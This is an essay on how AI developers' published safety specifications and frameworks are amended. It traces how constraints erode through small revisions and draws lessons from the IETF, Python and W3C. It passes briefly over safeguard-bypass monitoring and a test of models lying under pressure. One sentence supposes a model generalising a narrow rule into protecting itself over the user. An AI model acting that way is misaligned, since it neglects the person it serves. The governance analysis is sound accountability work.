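# Amending AI safety specifications over time without gradual erosion of their constraints

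## What AI safety specifications are and how their constraints erode

An AI safety specification is a document in which an AI developer states how its models should behave, or what the company must do before it trains or releases a model that could be dangerous. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind all publish such documents and revise them often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the company's main safety policy issued since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the revisions were small, but a series of small revisions can remove a protection that nobody would have agreed to drop all at once.

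### Two kinds of specification

Behaviour specifications set out how a model should behave. Developers around the world have begun to publish them, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026). OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic's specification, which it calls a constitution, is a long essay on Claude's values and character.

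Much of the text in such a document is guidance that a user may set aside. In a since-replaced version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user could cancel the advice against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Other provisions are constraints, which forbid or require something for the sake of safety. OpenAI gave the firmest of them "root" authority, so no developer, user or system message could override them during a conversation. The same version opened with a set of red lines, one of which was that OpenAI's models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as the creation of biological and nuclear weapons.

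In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation and partly because a narrow rule can teach a model something unintended about itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional might generalise this into caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic still keeps a few "hard constraints", because clear rules make violations easier to identify and because predictability matters more than flexibility when an error would be severe enough.

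Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, set rules for the company. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), each framework sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to testing its models against them, and specifies what must happen when a model crosses one. Twelve developers have published a framework since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the European Union and California now treat these frameworks as a means of holding developers accountable.

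One constraint in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training produce chemical or biological weapons. It commits Anthropic to "maintain or improve on" a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous exchanges) at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed for this purpose, controls on who can be exempted from the classifiers, and security measures.

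The same hazard can appear in both kinds of document. For example, the behaviour specification covers whether the model should refuse a request for help with a pathogen. The framework covers whether the model is capable of helping, and what filters and locks the company must therefore put around it.

### Why the documents have to change

Neither kind of document could stay fixed for long. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually prompts an update: public feedback, problems its staff find in testing, changes in higher-level policy, and new capabilities and products. OpenAI added rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18 in response to new capabilities and products. Old guidance also becomes outdated. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the 18 August update added principles on how models should relate to teenagers and removed advice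 written for models that did not yet reason before answering.

In October 2026 OpenAI went further and reorganised the whole Spec around five values. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that smarter models now take more consequential actions and need to exercise judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and still found them philosophically and practically similar.

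The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In May 2025 Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. After the edit, it excluded sophisticated insiders generally and any insider under a state's control.

Thresholds need revising because developers set them in advance and sometimes guess wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced that threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked to understand the threat, and no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3 safeguards.

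The threshold for automated AI research has caused more problems. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 and again in July, the second time to address a case where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate of progress stays level or slows. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might simply continue rather than accelerate. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the constraint applies in fewer situations than some readers of the earlier wording may have supposed.

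### Telling learning from erosion

Loosening a constraint, which means changing it to require less than before, can therefore be the right thing for a developer to do. Erosion is cumulative loosening through revisions that each look small or go unnoticed. Both result in a less strict specification, so an auditor can't tell from the text alone which has happened. A usable test consists of four questions about each change.

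- Did the developer state the change, plainly enough that a reader of its account would learn of it?
- Does evidence justify the change?
- Did someone entitled to approve it do so?
- Is the new text acceptable beside the original version, as well as beside the last one?

Anthropic's evaluation interval is a good test case. The company's first policy called for dangerous-capability tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and in the October 2024 version it lengthened the interval to six months. The update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reports both the delay and the new interval, so the company was open about the change, but its evidence for the change is weaker. Anthropic argues that the short interval forced teams into frequent, rushed testing at the expense of better methods. This is plausible, but a three-day overrun would more naturally support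 a few days' grace than a doubling of the interval.

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose part of the board. Six months was still a definite figure that an outsider could check, as the original was. On balance, the change looks like the result of learning, though part of the evidence for it is weak. Doubling the figure again on the same argument would be harder to defend.

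In July 2026, Anthropic changed who receives its unredacted Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. It used to share them with all staff who held regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives everyone else with clearance a minimally redacted copy. The company disclosed the change and explained that some material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing firm. The change looks modest compared with the previous version, but because 200 is a fixed number, the guaranteed share of staff who can check the company's full reasoning will shrink without any further amendment if the company keeps growing.

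Comparing the current text with the original matters most for auditors. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as part of the new baseline. Comparison with the original also keeps abrupt losses visible after people stop discussing them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, although it voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models that November, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

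### How small steps add up

The best-known study of gradual acceptance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Vaughan went through the records of the decision to launch and rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

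The design allowed no damage to the rings. When engineers found in 1981 that hot gas had eroded one of them on the shuttle's second flight, they investigated, worked out how much material a ring could lose and still seal, and accepted the risk through the proper channels. Later flights came back with more damage. Each time, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, judged it tolerable, flew again, and included it in the normal range they used to judge the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In 1985, after gas had burned through a primary ring, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the joint, but the project manager waived it for one flight after another. On the eve of the last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather, but they were arguing against a standard of acceptable damage that they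 had helped to loosen.

In this account, people followed procedure, but their point of comparison moved. At NASA it moved mostly in practice, while the written requirement stayed the same. This growing gap between an unchanged text and what people do under it is best called drift. Amending a specification can go further by writing the new normal into the text, which leaves no deviation to find. OpenAI's process leaves room for this. When training produces behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is right if the rule was wrong, but if the rule was right and merely hard to train, changing it accepts the deviation as normal, as NASA did with the O-rings.

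Small cuts to a safety requirement can add up quickly. Suppose a framework requires 100 hours of expert attack testing before a release, and each revision cuts the requirement by 5%. After *n* revisions, 100 × 0.95ⁿ hours remain, so twelve revisions leave about 54 hours. The first revision removes five hours and the twelfth removes less than three, so each cut is smaller than the last even as the total loss grows. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one never sees more than a 5% change.

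Real revisions strengthen constraints as well as weaken them, but constraints can still erode if most revisions weaken them. Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes he traced to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If nine revisions each cut a requirement by 5% and three each raised it by 5%, 73% of the original would remain. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because Zhu counted changes and did not measure their size. Most constraints are also expressed in words rather than numbers. When "must" becomes "should", or an item drops out of a list, there is no percentage to multiply, so the cumulative change is harder to track.

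### Three institutions that revise rules in public

Other organisations have been amending technical rules in public for decades. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains many of the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. It publishes them as RFCs, short for Requests for Comments, in a series that began in 1969, before the IETF existed. Anyone may write a draft, and the IETF has no formal membership. Volunteers, many of whom work for network and software companies, debate the drafts in working groups, largely by email. The chairs of a group judge whether it has reached rough consensus, which means it has answered the objections but not necessarily satisfied every objector. A steering group of experienced engineers then approves the document or sends it back. Equipment makers, software companies and open-source programmers implement the rules, but the IETF cannot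 compel them to do so.

Python is a programming language whose community makes major changes through Python Enhancement Proposals, or PEPs. An author writes the proposal and collects the arguments for and against it. Authors who aren't core developers need a core developer as a sponsor. Guido van Rossum, who created the language, made the final decisions until he stepped down in 2018. Since 2019, the core developers have elected a five-member steering council, which decides on proposals or delegates the decision. Core developers and other volunteers then build the change into CPython, the standard implementation, while separate projects such as PyPy adopt it on their own schedules.

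The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, sets standards for the web. Its members are dues-paying organisations, including browser makers. Working groups of members' representatives and invited experts write the drafts, and the wider membership reviews them. A draft becomes a formal Recommendation only after the working group has shown that people can implement it. In practice, the browser makers' choice is decisive. They showed little interest in building XHTML 2, the W3C's planned successor to the language of web pages, and the W3C gave it up in 2009.

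### Where the comparison is weak

All of these bodies coordinate implementers who can refuse a revision. If the IETF weakened a protocol for no good reason, companies could keep using the old version. An AI developer has no outside implementers who can refuse its changes. By its own description in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Its internal process somewhat resembles the IETF's, since any employee can comment or propose a change and staff from many departments approve the result. But everyone with a say over the final text works for the company bound by it.

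At Anthropic, one person holds several of these roles. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments to the policy, approves development and deployment decisions under it, and decides how to interpret it. The officer and the chief executive together make the final determination on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for proceeding relies heavily on risks that other developers already impose. Anthropic has given the Trust the power to call for external review of a Risk Report. It also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but that review covers compliance with procedure, not whether the decisions were sound. California law requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, but this requirement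 doesn't give anyone the power to veto the change.

Python comes closest to the AI developers' position, because largely the same people write changes, decide on them and build the main implementation. But a group that disliked the language's direction could still copy the code and continue from an older version, whereas a customer who dislikes the latest Model Spec cannot retrain OpenAI's model on last year's text. AI developers can adopt the standards bodies' drafting habits, public records and ways of handling objections with little change. The implementer's freedom to refuse changes does not carry over, so a developer that wants an equivalent has to give someone else the power to refuse them.

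Failures in a safety specification can also go unnoticed for longer than failures in an RFC. Two programs that interpret an RFC in incompatible ways may fail to communicate the first time they connect, and their developers will find out. A model trained under a loosened safety constraint can keep working well for almost everyone who uses it, because the harm that the constraint guarded against is rare or has not happened yet.

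## Writing constraints so that a change to them can be seen

Since the harm may be slow to appear, auditors usually have to find a loosened constraint by reading the text. How easily they can do so depends on how the developer wrote the constraint. A developer that promises to test its models "regularly" can halve its testing without changing the text. If it promised to test them every three months, it has to edit the number before it can test less often, and anyone who compares the two versions will see the edit.

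### Words with fixed meanings

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the IETF's standard vocabulary for obligations, which has three main grades. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD means that an implementer may ignore an item for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY marks an item as optional.

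SHOULD causes most of the trouble, because a writer can use it to avoid making a decision. In a statement on these keywords, the IESG (2025), the IETF's steering group, told authors not to choose SHOULD merely to avoid committing to a MUST, and asked them to explain what goes wrong if a reader ignores the advice. That August, in the IETF mailing list thread *Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*, one engineer advised authors to list any exceptions they know of in the rule itself, in the form "MUST ... UNLESS", and to keep SHOULD for exceptions they can't foresee. In the same thread, Carpenter (2025) wanted everyone who handles a draft to look out for SHOULDs with no explained exceptions and for overzealous MUSTs.

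In October 2025, OpenAI published a red line under which its models "should never" facilitate severe harms. OpenAI presumably meant an absolute prohibition, which in Bradner's vocabulary requires MUST NOT, because SHOULD NOT allows exceptions.

Bradner noted only that the keywords are "often" capitalised, and readers were unsure whether a lower-case "must" carried the same force. Leiba, in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (2017), settled this by limiting the defined meanings to words in capitals, so writers can still use "should" and "may" in their ordinary senses, as in "this may take an hour". The capitals let a reader search a document for its obligations, and they make an edit from MUST to SHOULD easy to notice.

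The search won't find every constraint, because a sentence can be binding without a keyword. The IESG's example is "The client sends a CR and LF after a command", which requires a program to end each command with two particular characters. Safety frameworks contain many such sentences. Zhu counted present-tense statements of practice as full-strength commitments, because policy documents usually express standing commitments this way. A company could still argue that such a sentence only described what it was doing at the time. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to audit its constraints should therefore go further than the IETF and put a keyword in each one.

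Bradner also asked authors to use these words only where programs need them to work together or where they limit potential harm. The same restraint makes sense in a safety framework. If a developer attaches MUST to trivial procedures, it will have to relax some of them before long, and readers will get used to seeing MUSTs removed.

### Binding text and explanatory text

Standards writers call text normative if it states what someone has to do, and informative if it only explains. When a document mixes the two, an author who edits an explanation can change a requirement by accident, or pass off a deliberate change as a clarification. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) asks authors to keep requirements out of abstracts, examples and captions, and generally out of appendices, so that the main text is complete without those parts.

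OpenAI made a similar distinction in its October 2025 Model Spec, which had an overview mainly for human readers, instructions for the model, and commentary in separate marked blocks. But the overview also contained the red lines, which bind the company rather than instruct the model. An auditor who skipped the overview as background would miss some of the document's most important commitments. OpenAI could prevent this by labelling each passage with the party it binds.

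Examples are harder to classify in a behaviour specification than in an internet standard. OpenAI illustrates its principles with sample requests, usually giving both a compliant answer and a violation. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies a plan, and the violation dwells on the need to justify the venture ethically. If OpenAI swapped the two labels, the expected behaviour would reverse without any change to the wording of the principle, so reviewers should treat changes to such examples as changes to the rule.

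Even the words that introduce a list can matter. Zhu treated a list after "including" as part of the duty, so dropping an item counted as a material change. A list after "for example" only illustrated a rule that stood without it. In version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that had reached a dangerous capability level would still count as acceptably safe "if, for example", certain conditions held. Google deleted "for example" in version 3.1 (2026). This looks like a tightening, since the conditions no longer read as samples from a longer list, though "only if" would have made clear that they were required.

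### Identifiers that survive renumbering

To compare two versions of a constraint, a reader first has to find both. Section numbers are unreliable for this because they shift whenever an author inserts a section above them, and names change too. Google's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was called "Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1" in version 2.0 and "ML R&D acceleration level 1" in version 3.0. Zhu had to match commitments across versions by subject, and gave each one his own code.

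A developer can make changes easier to audit by giving every constraint a permanent identifier, such as DEP-014, that doesn't depend on its place in the document. The identifier stays with the constraint when an author moves or rewords it. If the author splits the constraint in two, each half gets a new identifier and a note of where it came from. Nobody reuses an old identifier, so a deletion leaves a gap that a simple script can detect.

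A gap in the numbering would have exposed one of Anthropic's deletions in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. Zhu found that the promise was missing from version 3.0 and that Anthropic didn't mention it when describing the revision. Readers still have to compare the wording, because an author can keep a number and replace the duty attached to it.

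### Levels of authority in the Model Spec

The IETF's keywords indicate how strongly a rule binds, while OpenAI grades the rules in its Model Spec by who may set them aside during a conversation. The October 2025 version had five levels. A "developer" here is a customer who builds an application on the model, and a system message is one that OpenAI adds to the conversation.

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level |
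|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in the conversation, and not OpenAI's own system messages |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message |
| Developer | A developer, by explicit instruction |
| User | A developer or user, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | A developer or user, explicitly or through context |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as bans on contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm. If two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI uses the system level for rules that need to vary by product or by the user's age. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so someone who wants a different factual stance must ask for it explicitly. Tone and style are guidelines, and OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at that level to avoid being paternalistic.

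Changing a rule's level can matter more than changing its wording. If OpenAI moved a prohibition from root to user level without changing its wording, any user could switch it off by asking. A comparison of two versions therefore has to cover each rule's level as well as its wording.

Another weakness of system-level rules is that OpenAI can override them with a system message, which users may never see. A rule can therefore stop applying in some product without any amendment to the Spec. OpenAI limited this for its own consumer products by promising that customisation would not override anything above a guideline except to comply with the law. System messages can't override root rules, but root status only restricts what people can do in a conversation, and OpenAI can still rewrite a root rule in the next version.

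### How vague wording hides loosening

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria and found much of the language too vague to check. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating how to decide whether a case qualified. The study also found that Google replaced several definite phrases with vague ones between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework.

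The threshold for AI that accelerates AI research lost the most. In version 2.0, a model crossed it if the model "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, Google cut "can or" and replaced "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "from historical rates".

The missing "2x" is the most obvious loss, but "e.g." introduced the figure, so Google could say it was only ever an illustration. The loss of the dates is harder to defend. The years 2020–2024 were a fixed baseline, whereas "historical rates" can come to include recent years in which AI had already sped up the work. Suppose AI has doubled the rate of progress since 2024. That is a substantial acceleration over the 2020–2024 baseline, but it may be no acceleration over last year's pace.

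By dropping "can", Google also excluded any model that is able to accelerate research but that nobody has yet used that way, which is when a warning would be most useful. One argument for the cut is that a company can observe an effect more reliably than predict one. But Google DeepMind (2025) presented the whole revision as strengthening its risk assessment, and according to Zhu its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Google kept the new wording in version 3.1.

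Google also weakened its wording on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. In version 2.0, a safety case "will be updated" through attack testing and revisions to Google's analysis of threats. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. An outsider could have called a missing update a breach of the old wording. It is hard to see what would breach the new wording, because Google didn't specify who decides what is necessary or by what standard. Google removed "if deemed necessary" in version 3.1 but kept "may".

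Stelling and colleagues also report that version 2.0 named three governance bodies, including an AGI Safety Council, while version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". An outsider can ask whether a named council approved a release. Now that the names are gone, Google can move the decision to a different group without a visible edit to the framework.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave up a number in June 2026. Its criterion for deploying a system had been a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Zhu found that xAI had replaced this with acceptance criteria for each identified risk, "incorporating a margin of security". The old limit was lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. But anyone with access to the model could run the test and check the result, and nobody outside xAI can check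 a margin of unstated size.

Some of these changes may be improvements. Stelling and colleagues allow that a company may have learned that a commitment was badly calibrated, or may have changed only what it publishes rather than what it does. Google also tightened its framework in version 3.1 in a way that was easy to see. It raised the recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities from level 2 to a new level 2+, and gave examples of the extra measures, such as dedicated insider-risk teams. In the same version, it replaced a promise that the framework "will be updated" at least once a year with a promise that it "will be reviewed". This loosening is sensible, because a duty to rewrite a safety document every year, even when it needs no changes, creates extra opportunities for erosion.

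### A vague commitment rewritten

Google's version 3.0 sentence on safety cases leaves open who decides, what finding should prompt an update, and how soon the update has to follow. A developer that wanted a checkable commitment could write something like this (the council and the figures are invented):

> **DEP-014.** If monitoring of a released model finds three successful bypasses of the same safeguard within 30 days, the Safety Council MUST, within 14 days of the third, either approve a revised safety case or suspend access to the capability that the safeguard restricts. Bypasses during authorised testing do not count. *Rationale (informative).* The safety case relies on tests from before the release. Repeated bypasses suggest that the safeguard is weaker than those tests indicated. One bypass may be a fluke, and 14 days leaves time for a retest.

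Each part can now change separately, and each change would have a recognisable effect.

| Part | Current wording | Possible later edit | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | DEP-014 | Absent from the new version | The constraint is gone, and the gap in the sequence shows it |
| Actor | The Safety Council | "The appropriate team" | The company can choose who decides, case by case |
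| Trigger | Successful bypasses | "Bypasses that cause serious harm" | Nobody has to act until harm has occurred |
| Threshold | Three in 30 days | Five in 30 days | Two more bypasses can happen before anyone has to act |
| Required action | MUST revise or suspend within 14 days | SHOULD revise or suspend within 14 days | The council can make exceptions |
| Rationale | One bypass may be a fluke | "Most bypasses are harmless" | The duty is the same, but the case for loosening it has begun |

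Under the original sentence, Google could make most of these changes in practice without editing the text. The rewritten rule can still weaken while its text stays the same, because it will apply less often if the developer narrows its definition of a successful bypass or monitors less. The defined terms and the duty to monitor therefore need their own identifiers. A precise figure also gives staff a reason to count two related bypasses as one. Some figures will turn out to be wrong, as several of Anthropic's thresholds did, so the developer will have to amend them in public and defend the new ones.

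### Rules or judgement

Precision of this kind suits some constraints better than others, and developers disagree about how much of it a behaviour specification needs. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic relies mainly on explained values and keeps only a few hard constraints. OpenAI has preferred a larger body of published rules, although its October 2026 revision gave more weight to judgement. In March 2026, it argued that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit" and that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate what it should refuse.

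This is a strong argument about amendment, but slightly overstated. A company that wants to permit what a published rule forbids has to edit the rule or visibly break it. But a change can be explicit in the text without the company pointing it out, as happened with Google's research threshold. Rules also go out of date, as some of OpenAI's advice to earlier models did. Deleting an obsolete rule looks the same in a marked-up comparison as deleting a protection, and the more rules a document contains, the more of these deletions a reviewer has to sort through.

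Explained values need fewer amendments, because a model can apply a reason to a case that nobody foresaw. Reasons also help reviewers, since anyone who proposes to drop one of Anthropic's hard constraints, for example, has to argue that the company's published case for firm rules no longer applies to it. The drawback is that, outside the hard constraints, the document gives an auditor little to count. If Anthropic softened a paragraph about honesty, Claude's conduct might shift slightly in thousands of situations or not at all. An auditor couldn't tell which from the text and would have to test the model before and after the change.

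A developer doesn't have to make the same choice for every provision. Where loosening a provision could contribute to mass casualties, it is worth accepting some rigidity to make the change visible, and both companies write firm prohibitions there. Guidance on when to offer sympathy gains little from a numerical threshold. The difficult cases are in between, such as how far an autonomous agent may go without asking. For these, OpenAI lists considerations, such as keeping actions proportionate and preferring reversible ones, which the model has to balance against finishing the task quickly. An auditor would notice if OpenAI removed one of these considerations, but not if it began training its models to give that consideration less weight.

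## Numbering, freezing and archiving versions

An auditor can tell that a provision was removed from a specification only if the earlier text still exists and has its own label. If a developer overwrites a file but keeps its name, two people can both cite "version 2" while reading different rules. Standards bodies have several ways to prevent this, and AI developers use some of them, though unevenly.

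### How an RFC changes

The IETF's basic method is to leave the old document unchanged and publish a new one. For example, RFC 2026, published in 1996, sets out the IETF's standards process. To change part of it, an author writes a new RFC, which goes through review and approval and gets its own number. The new RFC's header lists RFC 2026 as a document it "updates", and the publishers add a matching "updated by" link to the old one's index entry. Both stay in force and must be read together. To replace RFC 2026 entirely, an author writes an RFC that "obsoletes" it. The old text stays online under its old number, with a link to its replacement.

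Corrections follow the same principle. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft successor to RFC 2026, allows the IETF to republish an RFC to fix an important error, but only under a new number. Other mistakes go into a separate list of errata, which the RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* divides into technical and editorial errors. According to the IETF's *Handling Errata Reports* (2025), a reviewer verifies each report, rejects it, or holds it for the document's next revision. Verified errata appear beside the RFC, not inside it. The IESG also told reviewers to reject any erratum that proposes a significant change, because such a change needs a new RFC.

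The drawback is that the current rules can end up scattered across several documents. In 2024 the RFC Editor's index listed fifteen later RFCs that had updated RFC 2026, some of them since replaced. The IETF therefore gives some documents a second label, a BCP (Best Current Practice) number, which stays the same while the RFCs behind it change. BCP 9 refers to the current standards process, whichever documents contain it. In early 2026 it covered eight RFCs, so a reader could find them all in one place but still had to work out how they fitted together. Salz and Bradner's draft would merge them. According to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page, the draft was still under review in its working group in July 2026.

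The word "updates" is also ambiguous. Kühlewind and Krishnan (2026), in *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, report that some working groups reserve it for fixes that every new implementation must include, while others use it for optional extensions. They propose "amends" for mandatory changes, "extends" for optional additions and "see also" for looser connections. A reader could then tell from the label whether a new document affects their obligations, though not whether it increases or reduces them.

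A program built to the original RFC still conforms to that RFC after an amendment. This suits equipment makers, who can't replace every device at once. The same rule would be a serious flaw in a safety framework, because a company could choose whichever version was more convenient. Each version of a framework therefore needs a date on which it replaces the previous one.

### An exception to the rule against editing

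Until January 2025, the IETF's policy was that published RFCs "are not changed". *RFC Formats and Versions* (Hoffman and Flanagan) replaced that sentence with one that lets the publisher reissue an RFC, provided that the new version preserves the meaning "to the greatest extent possible". Since 2019, the publisher has generated the web, plain-text and PDF copies of each new RFC from a master file. Some of these master files contained formatting errors, and the software that reads them has changed. In February 2026, *RFC Editor Model (Version 3)* (Hoffman and Rossi) replaced RFC 9280 as the document that governs the series, and kept the new rule.

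The publisher may now alter the file of a published RFC but is supposed to preserve its meaning. Hoffman and Flanagan accept some risk that a reissue will change the meaning by accident.

The IETF handled this loosening well. In June 2024, its *Extended Community Call for Comments* (2024) highlighted that RFCs would "no longer be immutable". The new policy document quotes the old sentence and the new one together. The publisher has to keep a public record of each reissue with a short reason, and archive every earlier copy, dated and as easy to reach as the current one, so anyone who suspects that a reissue changed the meaning can check. Hoffman and Rossi even kept RFC 9280's section numbers, which made the introduction unusually long but makes the two documents easier to compare. However, the RFC Editor's errata page still gives the old rule as the reason for keeping errata separate.

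### Snapshots and living standards

The W3C gives each publication two addresses. One contains the date and always leads to that snapshot, which the W3C changes only to make trivial repairs. The other is a "latest version" address, which leads to the newest snapshot. Someone drafting a contract can cite the dated address, and a programmer who wants current advice can bookmark the latest one. Each snapshot is complete, so readers don't have to assemble the rules from several amendments.

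Each Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) has a status label, so readers can tell what kind of document they have. A PEP starts as a Draft and may become Accepted and then Final, or it may be Rejected or Withdrawn. If a later proposal replaces it, it becomes Superseded, with a link to the replacement. Authors generally stop making substantial edits once a PEP is Final. It then serves as a record of the decision, while the language's reference manual describes current behaviour. A few PEPs, such as the style guide, are marked Active, and their maintainers keep editing them.

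People from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the WHATWG in 2004 to keep developing HTML, the language of web pages, while the W3C was working on XHTML 2. The two bodies later cooperated on HTML5, but in 2011 the WHATWG dropped version numbers and declared HTML a "living standard", which its editors would revise continuously. The W3C wanted a finished version and kept publishing numbered ones, including HTML5 in 2014 and HTML 5.2 in 2017. For several years, the web had two HTML standards that differed in detail, until the W3C agreed in 2019 to stop publishing its own. The WHATWG now maintains the only text, and the W3C reviews and endorses periodic snapshots of it.

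A living standard has a practical advantage over a fixed snapshot. Browser makers ship new versions every few weeks, and a programmer who works from an old snapshot may reproduce a mistake that the editors fixed long ago. Behaviour specifications also go out of date. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so a text that stayed fixed for two years would soon be useless as a description of what OpenAI intends.

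A living document gives readers no fixed text to hold anyone to. If a model does something harmful in March and the developer edits the relevant rule in April, an investigator needs the March text. Continuous editing also leaves no set time for people to review changes. People are more likely to compare a numbered release with the last one than to read forty small edits spread over a year. The WHATWG solves the first problem by keeping a permanent copy of the HTML standard as it stood after every edit. The second problem remains, but it matters less for HTML than it would for a safety framework, because browser makers follow the standard's edits closely.

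On balance, developers can reasonably keep behaviour specifications as living documents if they archive every version. Safety frameworks should change only in separate, numbered releases, because a company shouldn't be able to casually adjust a commitment it has made.

### What AI developers do

OpenAI labels versions of the Model Spec by date, which leaves little room for error, and keeps the text in a public repository where anyone can compare two versions. Anthropic numbers the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its list (Anthropic, 2026) gives the date each one took effect.

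Readers can learn little about what changed from Anthropic's version numbers, because a loosening and a tightening each raised the second digit by one. Version 2.2, a "minor revision", loosened the policy by excluding more insiders from the attackers the company's security had to withstand. Version 3.2 tightened it by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

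Developers have also replaced safety-framework files at the same address or under the same version label. Zhu found nine such files. People who saved copies before and after a replacement would have different texts under the same name and no reason to suspect it.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal where it publishes the document. The reason may be innocent, since a compliance portal is mainly for showing what applies now. But without the earlier texts, readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what changed.

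In both cases, an outsider depends on someone else having kept a copy. Zhu took fourteen of his files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, and couldn't recover three versions that he knew had existed. He also recorded a hash for each file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters even a comma. If a developer published a hash with each release, readers could check that their copy was the original, and the developer could no longer replace a file under the same label without leaving evidence. Publishing hashes takes almost no effort, so there seems to be little reason not to do it.

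### A version number that shows direction

A frozen archive lets readers find out what changed, and a better numbering scheme would help them decide which versions are worth opening. Many software developers use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The first number goes up when a release may break programs that relied on the old one, the second when it adds something without breaking anything, and the third when it only fixes faults.

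A safety specification can use the same form, with loosening in place of breakage:

- Raise the first (major) number if the revision makes any constraint demand less in any situation, whatever else it does.
- Raise the second (minor) number if it tightens or adds constraints and loosens none.
- Raise the third (patch) number if it changes only the wording and leaves every obligation as it was.

When one number goes up, the numbers after it return to zero, but the first number never resets. A reader who last looked at version 2.3.0 and now finds 5.1.0 knows that three releases since then have loosened something.

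An invented rule, DEP-014, can serve as a test. If a safeguard is successfully bypassed three times within 30 days, the rule gives a Safety Council 14 days to revise a safety case or suspend access. Suppose the framework starts at version 1.0.0 and its author makes five edits, one per release.

| Edit | Effect | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Within 14 days of" becomes "no later than 14 days after" | The duty is the same | 1.0.1 |
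| The deadline falls from 14 days to 10 | The council has to act sooner | 1.1.0 |
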